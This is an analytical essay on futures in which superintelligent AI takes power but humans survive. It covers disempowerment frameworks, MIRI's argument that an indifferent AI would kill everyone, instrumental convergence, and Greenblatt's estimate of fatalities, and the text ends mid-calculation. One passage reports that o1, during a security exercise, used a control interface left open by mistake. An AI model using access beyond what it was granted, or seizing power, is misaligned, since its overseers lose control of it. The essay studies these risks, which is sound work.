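# Superintelligent AI and the Human Future Short of Extinction: Powerlessness, Stewardship and Welfare

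## The outcomes between human control and human extinction

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. It would surpass artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a system that matches people at most such work. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold, and the people who build AI define it loosely. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called it "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". People might continue to direct the technology for their own purposes, or it might kill them all. A wide range of futures lies between these two outcomes, in which humanity survives but no longer decides the future of civilisation, or no longer decides it alone.

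Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity intend. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which counts as fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. Disempowerment means humans lose the ability to shape large decisions about their future.

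Alignment does not guarantee that humans stay in charge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Humans could also be disempowered without an AI takeover. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions two other routes. A group of humans could use AI to seize power from everyone else, or AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and steer it.

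### Influence and welfare

People discussing such futures often conflate how much influence humans would keep with how well their lives would go. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to separate the two in November 2026, when he denied that he wanted humanity to hand its decisions to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared governance by AI to autocracy. He doubts that autocrats make better decisions than democracies, but thinks people should not give up self-determination even if they did. That argument works only if influence has some value apart from its effect on welfare.

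*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A nation is not in control if it votes for plans nobody can carry out, or if an AI chooses all its wishes and then grants them. The paper also treats control as relative to a level and to a particular person or group, so a town could run its own schools well while having no say in what happens to the planet. The grid below concerns this kind of influence at the highest level, over the direction of civilisation.

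| | People live well | People live badly |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep influence | Elected governments decide how capable AI may become, and it cures diseases and does the dull work | One ruler commands an obedient superintelligence, and everyone else lives in fear |
| Humans lose influence | AI runs the economy and the state and keeps people rich, healthy and safe | AI confines people, or works them hard for its own ends |

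OpenAI's proposal aims for both influence and welfare. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits would change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

The tyrant appears in the upper row because Bales defines humanity as losing influence only when no human process shapes civilisation, and a single dictator's whims are a human process. This definition usefully separates rule by AI from human tyranny, but it oddly implies that humanity can keep its influence while almost every human has none.

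Dean Ball shows that losing influence would determine little about people's welfare. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that OpenAI published as his own view, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than rivals that pair humans with AI. Human managers only slow such a firm down, so its owners have a strong reason to stop managing it. If this happened across the economy, people would no longer be the leading force in commerce. Ball leaves open what would happen to them then. They might live off the wealth of machines that valued them, or they might just matter less and less.

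In San Francisco, the comfortable version of human disempowerment is called "handover". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told Teslo that permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he thought it much better than everybody dying.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. Some of these futures include cyborgs (people who have merged with machines) and uploads (human minds copied into and run on computers). The placements below are based on Conn's summaries, and several are arguable.

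| Scenario | In brief | Human influence | Human welfare | Humans survive? | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Shared | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Kept | Good or bad, depending on who controls it | Yes | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone building another | Kept, except over technology | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
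| Protector god | A hidden AI maximises happiness and preserves the feeling of control | Largely lost | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Lost | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Zookeeper | AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Lost | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads share a world without property | Kept | Good | Yes | None mentioned |
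| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | Kept by a few | Bad | Yes | No |
| Reversion | Society returns to a life like that of the Amish | Kept | Uncertain | Yes | No |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | None | None | No | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | None | Good until the end | No | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means first | None | None | No | No |

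Only six of the twelve scenarios clearly combine human survival with superintelligence, and they do not fit neatly into the grid. The protector god is hard to place because people there believe they run their own affairs and are mostly wrong. The gatekeeper takes only one decision away from people, though it may be the largest one. None of the twelve, at least in Conn's versions, resembles the drift that Ball describes, where people lose their place without any one AI ruling them.

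### Power over people and power to do things

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that humans do not necessarily lose power when AI gains it, because the word "power" has two meanings. One person has power over another to the extent that she can get him to do things he otherwise would not do. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. If someone holds illegitimate power over you, you suffer a loss that Bales calls domination. Legitimate power is different. If a basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their good, we would not say that he disempowers them. One person can also gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients.

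The usual argument that AI would seek power concerns power to do things. Money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has reason to acquire them. This alone does not imply that humans would lose out. That conclusion also requires showing that AI would gain power over people, or that the way it gained or used its other powers would hurt them.

Bales considers both possibilities, assuming that AI systems become powerful and have no concern for human flourishing. Such a system might want power over people to use their labour and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But these reasons apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range is too weak to control people, and one above it may not benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. Even within the zone, a system would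 need to gain more from force than from trade. Countries often gain more by trading with their neighbours than by invading them, and an AI that attacked humans would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

An AI could take land, energy or materials that people need without giving anyone orders, and it might do so even if humans were useless and harmless to it. The route through resources therefore doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. Whether the AI would take enough to matter depends on what Bales, following earlier work, calls the scope of its goals. A trading system that only has to advise on one stock within the next minute needs very little, while a system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

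Bales distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment besides domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation, which corresponds closely to the influence side of the grid. Incapacitation is related to welfare but is not quite the same as a loss of welfare, since an AI could keep people happy even if they could not build lives of their own.

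In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth could flourish and govern themselves, but they would have no say in nearly everything that happens. This could come about because the AI systems cared a little about humans, or because humans held weapons destructive enough to make the Earth not worth taking. Bales leaves it partly open whether such people count as disempowered, because he thinks the answer depends on how bad their situation would be.

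The claim that AI could gain power without harming people faces a serious objection. On a view that Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, someone who can control others at will dominates them, even without using that ability. Bales grants that sufficiently powerful AI would plausibly dominate humans in this sense, but his own argument concerns power that AI actually exercises. On Pettit's view, a benevolent AI that could overrule everyone but never did would dominate people, even though it left their daily lives unchanged.

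Humans losing control also doesn't imply that AI gains it. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI is enough. If AI systems garbled the information a food supply depended on, people would no longer be able to feed themselves reliably, even though no AI had taken control.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is far more capable than people and pursues broad goals without limit, as the best-known proponents of that case assume. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and calls the matter unsettled. AI has become much more capable since his paper appeared in April 2024, but that alone does not show that future systems would pursue goals without limit.

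### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets this standard. The test is whether people can use working institutions to change the objectives that AI serves, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements that govern it, not whether they supervise every machine.

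Sienicki and Sienicki keep present influence apart from the prospect of recovery by giving each its own symbol. *H* stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way:

*Q* = P(no permanent loss of agency | hazardous process)

*H* and *Q* can differ widely. Suppose a country lets AI run its government for two years, under a law that ends the arrangement and with officials who still know how to do the work. *H* is low during those years, but *Q* may be high. *Q* may be falling even while *H* is high, if people still make most decisions but have stopped training anyone to run the power grid or the courts without AI. There is no agreed way to measure either number, so the notation only helps to state the question clearly.

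The same framework exposes a gap in any estimate of risk that counts only disasters. If *E* is an existential outcome (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment) and *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Gradual disempowerment falls under the second term. An analyst who leaves that term out has in effect assumed that it is zero.

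Permanence is also hard to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by some date shows only that recovery has not happened yet, and that a claim of permanence must explain why people could not recover later. One explanation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence* and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites, is that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Where nobody has seized power, permanence would need a different explanation, such as the loss of skills and institutions that people could not rebuild.

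### The views and what divides them

In late 2026 superintelligence remains hypothetical. AI does a growing share of the work of developing its successors, but it still can't do so without people. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude, and that mathematicians were still checking it. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

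In four views of the future, humanity survives superintelligent AI. In the first, AI takes power but keeps people alive, because sparing them takes few resources or because it has some use or regard for them. In the second, firms, governments and individuals hand over one task after another until human choices no longer affect much, without AI ever seizing power. In the third, some people hope for a steward, an AI that holds decisive power and uses it for the good of humans. In the fourth, intelligence is limited in what it can predict or in how fast it can act on the physical world, so the systems that run the world will still need people or give them a say.

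Proponents of the rival view do not claim to know how events would unfold once a superintelligence escaped human control, but they tend to expect that no humans would survive. Their central case is an indifferent AI, whose aims give no weight to whether humans live or die. If they are right, the lower row of the grid describes at most a brief stage before extinction.

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is how fast AI could improve once it does AI research itself, because a takeoff of a few days would leave no time for a gradual loss of influence or for anyone to correct a mistake. The second is how long AI would need human labour. While people still build the chip factories and repair the power lines, an AI that killed them would cut off its own supplies, but robots or more exotic manufacturing could end that protection. The third is whether people without influence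 would live well, which determines whether rule by a steward would be a success or a failure despite its comforts.

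## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would leave no humans alive

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue that an AI indifferent to humans would kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, because it would have better uses for the resources people need to live.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the basic version of the argument. It has four premises:

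1. More matter and energy would help an AI with nearly any aim.
2. Humans live on matter and energy that the AI could use, and their bodies contain some of it.
3. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival to the first.
4. The AI gives no weight to whether humans live or die.

Soares concludes that the AI would remove humans once it could do so easily. He thinks the resources it would gain and the danger of a rival would each be reason enough.

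An indifferent AI could burn the biosphere for energy and also collect sunlight. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not rechecked the figure. The gain is small and the AI could collect it only once, but it would take anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses, because extra energy lets it think, design and expand sooner.

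Taking the Sun's energy would kill people anyway. An AI might surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze. Replying to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

Soares grants that humans alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but a rival AI they built could be. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to monitor them while they looked for ways around the monitoring. Christiano disagreed about how much it would take to guard against humans. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious inconvenience from them well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This greatly weakens the motive for killing people but doesn't remove it, because an AI with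 no regard for them would use even that small amount only if killing them took more.

### The price of the Earth's sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, known as effective accelerationists, have argued that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. His answer begins with the Earth's share of the Sun's light. By the time that light reaches us it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is about 150 billion metres, and the Earth blocks a disc whose radius *R* is about 6.4 million metres. The share is

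π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a hole for the Earth would give up that fraction of its income. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to send you the money. Even if he threw $77 at things at random, he would run out after about two billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

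The $77 pays only for the light that reaches the Earth at a given moment. The Earth moves around the Sun, so a hole of that size has to move with it, and collectors have to keep getting out of the way. A fixed gap would have to cover the whole band that the Earth passes through in a year. That band is 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, so the cost becomes

(2*R* × 2π*d*) / 4π*d*² = *R* / *d* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

which is more than 90,000 times as much. On Arnault's scale it comes to roughly $7 million. (Both figures treat the Sun as a point. Since it is really a disc, collectors close to it would need to leave a wider opening.) An AI with no regard for people would refuse either price. The difference matters for an AI with very slight regard, which might pay $77 and balk at $7 million, or might pay at first and later stop maintaining the moving hole.

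Yudkowsky also calculates how much energy people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so in a much smaller solar system than ours.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

Perhaps people could trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to want the cookie, value it at more than $77 and have no cheaper way to get one.

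The economist's reason for optimism is the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo formulated in the nineteenth century. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
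| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 and 20). If Freedonia instead makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes only 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. The swap helps both because in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as the 2 they agreed on, leaves both better off.

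Trading has saved Freedonia one hour. But if it could seize the land and fuel that support Sylvania's 45 hours of work, it could use them to support 45 more hours of its own. In that time Freedonians could make 75 hot dogs, while Sylvanians make only 45. Freedonia would lose the hour it saved by trading but gain 45 hours.

Let *v* be what the stronger party gains by trading with someone, *r* the value of that person's resources in their best other use, and *k* the cost of taking them. Taking pays better than trading when

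*r* − *k* > *v*

Ricardo's law shows that *v* can be positive even when the weaker party is worse at everything. The law puts no limit on *r*, because it assumes that both parties go on existing and keep what they have. Bales's comparison with neighbouring countries depends mostly on *k*, since neighbours fight back, whereas a superintelligence might easily overcome human resistance.

Yudkowsky uses horses as an example of workers whom the law of comparative advantage did not protect. Once people had cars, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay, and many horses went to the glue factory. Soares observes that plenty of horses are still around, but mostly because people like them. Cows survive because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the cow population may collapse too. Similarly, Soares expects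 an AI to stop trading with humans once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Horses never had votes, property or weapons, so the analogy with horses fits an AI that can override human institutions much better than an economy that people still govern. Falling wages in such an economy would be a different kind of problem. But human institutions have not always protected the weaker side. For example, Europeans took Native Americans' land despite trading with them for centuries.

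### Whether any AI would want everything

Yudkowsky's argument requires only one superintelligence that keeps taking more resources and that the others do not stop, even if some superintelligences might use only a few gigawatts and harm nobody. He expects AI companies to build one. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or another company would continue, because an AI that works harder on difficult problems earns more. He proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

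Yudkowsky also thinks that training for difficult problems produces persistence. In his example, from 2024, OpenAI gave its model o1 a security exercise that required breaking into a program and retrieving hidden text. A fault kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but tries to keep every pawn because it searches thoroughly for winning moves. Making it give up a pawn once a win was certain would take extra design.

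The o1 episode is good evidence that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but weak evidence that it would seek unlimited resources, since the task was over once the model had the text. An AI could pursue a small goal relentlessly without needing the Sun's energy.

Competition might push even AIs with small goals to take more resources. *On Eating the Sun* compares a world in which AI systems act like a single agent with one in which they compete. Competitors would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines, because more machines and better technology would give them an advantage. A coordinated group might be more careful about decisions that are hard to reverse. The essay predicts that such a group would still use the Sun, since it could later convert the machines into other machines. It also predicts that AI will use most of the Sun's mass and energy within 10,000 years.

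Christiano also considers competition between AI systems dangerous, and thinks it is more likely than indifference alone to cause human extinction after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would barely change the total resources AI systems can obtain, but it could greatly change which system gets them, so an AI at war might take resources it would otherwise have left alone. Soares does not expect long struggles of this kind because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

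Yudkowsky has two more technical reasons to doubt that modest aims would last. One concerns "satisficing", which means stopping at a result that is good enough. A satisficing AI could build a successor with unlimited aims, because that would also achieve a good enough result. But this shows only that the AI could build such a successor, and it could just as well do nothing.

His other reason is that an aim covering the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a hundred aims, at least one will probably lack such limits, and the AI can then always achieve that aim a little better with a little more energy. The essay offers no experiment to support this conjecture about how training works.

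### The dispute over instrumental convergence

The first premise rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most intelligent agents would pursue certain things, such as survival, resources and power, because they are useful for so many final aims. Steve Omohundro developed the thesis in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that gave it more digits, and destroy them as soon as doing so would give it more.

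Several philosophers think the thesis claims too much. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, but he won't spend his life pursuing it. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to the shop to accumulate resources.

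Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later, but he finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources because doing so "promotes" almost any goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion supports this assumption.

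Even an AI's tendency to preserve its desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. This would undermine predictions that an AI must defend its aims, but it is only limited reassurance, because an AI with modest aims would not be rationally required to keep them either.

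Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). On some precise versions of this idea, an agent with random aims is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But no such measure can rank every pair of positions.

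His proof uses a case with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, while the other nine have a 1/12 chance each. An agent that is easy to please values every outcome at 1 except one, which it values at 0. It can expect 1 in A and 11/12 in B, so it prefers A. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It can expect 1/9 in A and 1/4 in B, so it prefers B. If we know nothing about an agent's aims, we cannot say which position it would regard as more powerful.

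This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could in any other position. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, except to agents whose prospects are already excellent or who would have to give up too much to seek it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little about AI systems in a world like ours, where nobody can realistically hope to control everything. But Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI that could take nearly everything while giving up little, so his result supports their argument more than it weakens it.

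In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis mathematically. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple environment, an agent earns more reward by moving to where it can still reach more states. An agent that has been shut down can reach no other states, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the same theorem after replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, closed network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. Either we could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland or, as seems much more likely, counting the states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do. If so, the theorem gives little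 support to predictions about real systems.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects instead that stories of instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal, whereas an agent with many values has to compromise between them. Yudkowsky's remark about a hundred wants anticipates this, since his argument requires only one want that more energy can always help satisfy. Having many values would protect people only if some of those values favoured people or at least conflicted with taking everything.

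### Indifference is an assumption

The sunlight argument shows that humanity cannot rely on the size of the solar system for its survival. Yudkowsky claims only this, and says that the argument refutes one bad argument among several. It does not show that an AI would be indifferent to humans. After objections from Christiano and others, Soares added a line to the top of his post clarifying that it concerns only an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity". He acknowledges that predicting that everyone will die also requires an argument that AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

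Thorstad's main criticism is that most AI systems might find power useful and still not pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He would find a bank's money useful, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that today's language models already grasp such considerations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do. The bank example does show that an agent's other values can outweigh the usefulness of power, but a truly indifferent AI would have no such values concerning humans.

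Yudkowsky and Soares made the wider case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their case as saying that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would mean the end of life on Earth. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, names two central points. The first is that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, which extends the argument about horses from labour to every other use an AI might have for people. The second is that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount, a premise that the sunlight argument does not establish.

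In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a mechanical mind could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people carefully crafted it to (quoted in Huntington, 2026, a review with the same title). They doubt this would happen without such work, because "these qualities we hold dear are not maximally useful". Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and that this might be enough for it to leave humans alive.

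## The view that humans would be kept alive without power

An AI that cared even slightly about people might take all power and still let them live, because keeping them alive would use almost none of its resources. Christiano has defended this view against Soares and Yudkowsky for several years. Ryan Greenblatt estimated probabilities for it in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Christiano and Greenblatt both think a takeover could kill billions of people and would leave the survivors without power, and they reject only the claim that everyone would almost certainly die.

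Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an indifferent AI with complete power would kill everyone. But an AI could be misaligned enough to seize power and still slightly prefer that people live.

### What it would cost to spare people

For an AI, the main drawback of keeping humans alive is delay. After a takeover, it might want to build factories, power stations and spacecraft as fast as it could, and building at that speed could wreck the climate or even boil the oceans. To spare people, it would have to slow down to build shelters and move everyone into them. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guesses it would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that if AI developed as quickly as MIRI expects, the delay would be only hours or days.

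Delay costs resources because the universe is expanding, which carries galaxies permanently out of reach. On a common estimate, a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and it loses roughly one of them for every few years it waits. If it loses one every three years, the cost of a year's delay, as a share of everything it could have reached, is

(1/3) / (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹

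which is less than a tenth of a billionth. A month costs a twelfth of that. This fits Greenblatt's own figure of well under a billionth of the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

An AI that cared very little about humans might look for a way to keep them alive with fewer resources. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take the most, though Greenblatt still puts it below a billionth of the AI's resources. Sheltering people on a ruined planet would take less, and scanning everyone's brain and running the uploads on a computer might take only a trillionth. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would still object after thinking it over.

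Christiano compares these costs with what people spend on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species. Most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Humanity would also stand out to an AI much more than a stranger asking for $77 stands out to Yudkowsky's billionaire, because humanity would have built the AI and be the only civilisation it had met.

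History is less encouraging. People have driven many species to extinction and treated conquered peoples terribly, even when restraint would have required little sacrifice. Those who think humans would survive reply that the species now in danger are mostly the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that a superintelligence would find it far easier than a government does to notice and act on a small priority.

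### Where slight concern might come from

Companies train language models on text that people wrote, then reward them for behaving in ways people like. Christiano thinks this could leave traces of human values in an AI even if its makers failed to align it. His main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care a little about weaker creatures even though nobody designed them to. He estimates that people would together spend more than a millionth of their resources on giving such creatures what they want. An AI unwilling to spend even a trillionth would have to be a million times less kind.

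Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many particular details, and that a very different mind would fill in those details differently and probably end up with nothing people would recognise as kindness. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument by listing about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as that our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among allies and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate causes each pushed humans towards kindness, then kindness is not a fluke, and another kind of mind would probably have its own causes of kindness.

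Christiano grants an important difference between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human values while our ancestors were not very clever, and it had little time to remove kindness once they could work out when kindness would benefit them. AI companies keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so if kindness often lowered an AI's score, training would eventually remove it.

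One species is too small a sample to support a confident estimate either way. Christiano uses the example mostly to argue against certainty. He can imagine evidence that would lower the chance of slight concern to 50%, but not to 10%.

His argument also allows for much less welcome preferences. If training could leave an AI with a trillionth part of kindness, it could also leave it with an equally slight wish to dominate people or do something strange with the Earth. If sparing people takes very few resources, a tiny preference for or against it could decide what happens to them.

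### Payment from other civilisations

Even an AI that didn't care about humans might save people, or scans of their brains, to sell to aliens it met as it spread through space, if those aliens wanted humans to survive. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that such a sale is plausible. He doesn't think it should reassure anyone, since most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and an alien zoo restored their minds much later. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that ordinary kindness in the aliens would not be enough, because they would have to care so much about humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for losing them.

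Greenblatt also considers cooperation between parties that never meet, which philosophers call acausal trade. As *Acausal Trade* defines it, each of two agents benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. Suppose two strangers in different galaxies can each work out how the other thinks. Each could do the other a small favour because she expects the other to do the same only if she does. If the universe is large enough, some civilisations have built AI that shares their values. Under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, these would include other versions of our own civilisation. These civilisations might use a little of their wealth to make whatever a misaligned AI wants, provided that AIs of its kind spare the people who built them.

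A related idea uses simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. A civilisation that had succeeded with AI could simulate many AIs that believe they have just won a war against their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that had won such a war could not be sure it was not simulated, so it would have a small reason to behave kindly too. A contributor to the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* holds that this works even under causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes.

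Soares has argued that decision theory would not give a superintelligent AI a reason to keep a bargain to spare humanity. In a real bargain, what each side does depends on what the other will do. But humanity would probably release an AI without being able to tell whether it would keep its promises, so an AI that intended to break them would do as well as one that intended to keep them. He compares humanity to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which you gain by cheating because it will cooperate whatever you do.

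Distant civilisations might judge the AI better than we can, but they would still have to offer it something it wanted. Soares doubts that they would choose to rescue humans when they could do more good with the same resources at home. He also thinks a superintelligence could tell a simulation from reality, partly because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. If distant civilisations did secure our survival, he says, we would owe it to their charity rather than to our own bargaining.

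Some defenders of the idea describe it as insurance. Before any civilisation knows whether its AI will turn out well, all of them would benefit from agreeing that the successful ones will give up a little to rescue the others. Critics answer that if humanity was always very likely to fail, careful civilisations would not want to insure it, just as healthy people do not want to share the risk of cancer with a lifelong smoker.

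Researchers can study how training shapes an AI's preferences, but nobody has observations that bear on these distant payments. Even so, Greenblatt relies a little more on payment than on kindness. In reply to readers, he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind without being paid at roughly 50%.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

The estimate in Redwood Research's notes assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over. It covers deaths from industrial expansion, an active wish to harm people, and the takeover itself.

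Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a slight motive would not suffice. The chance that the motive exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

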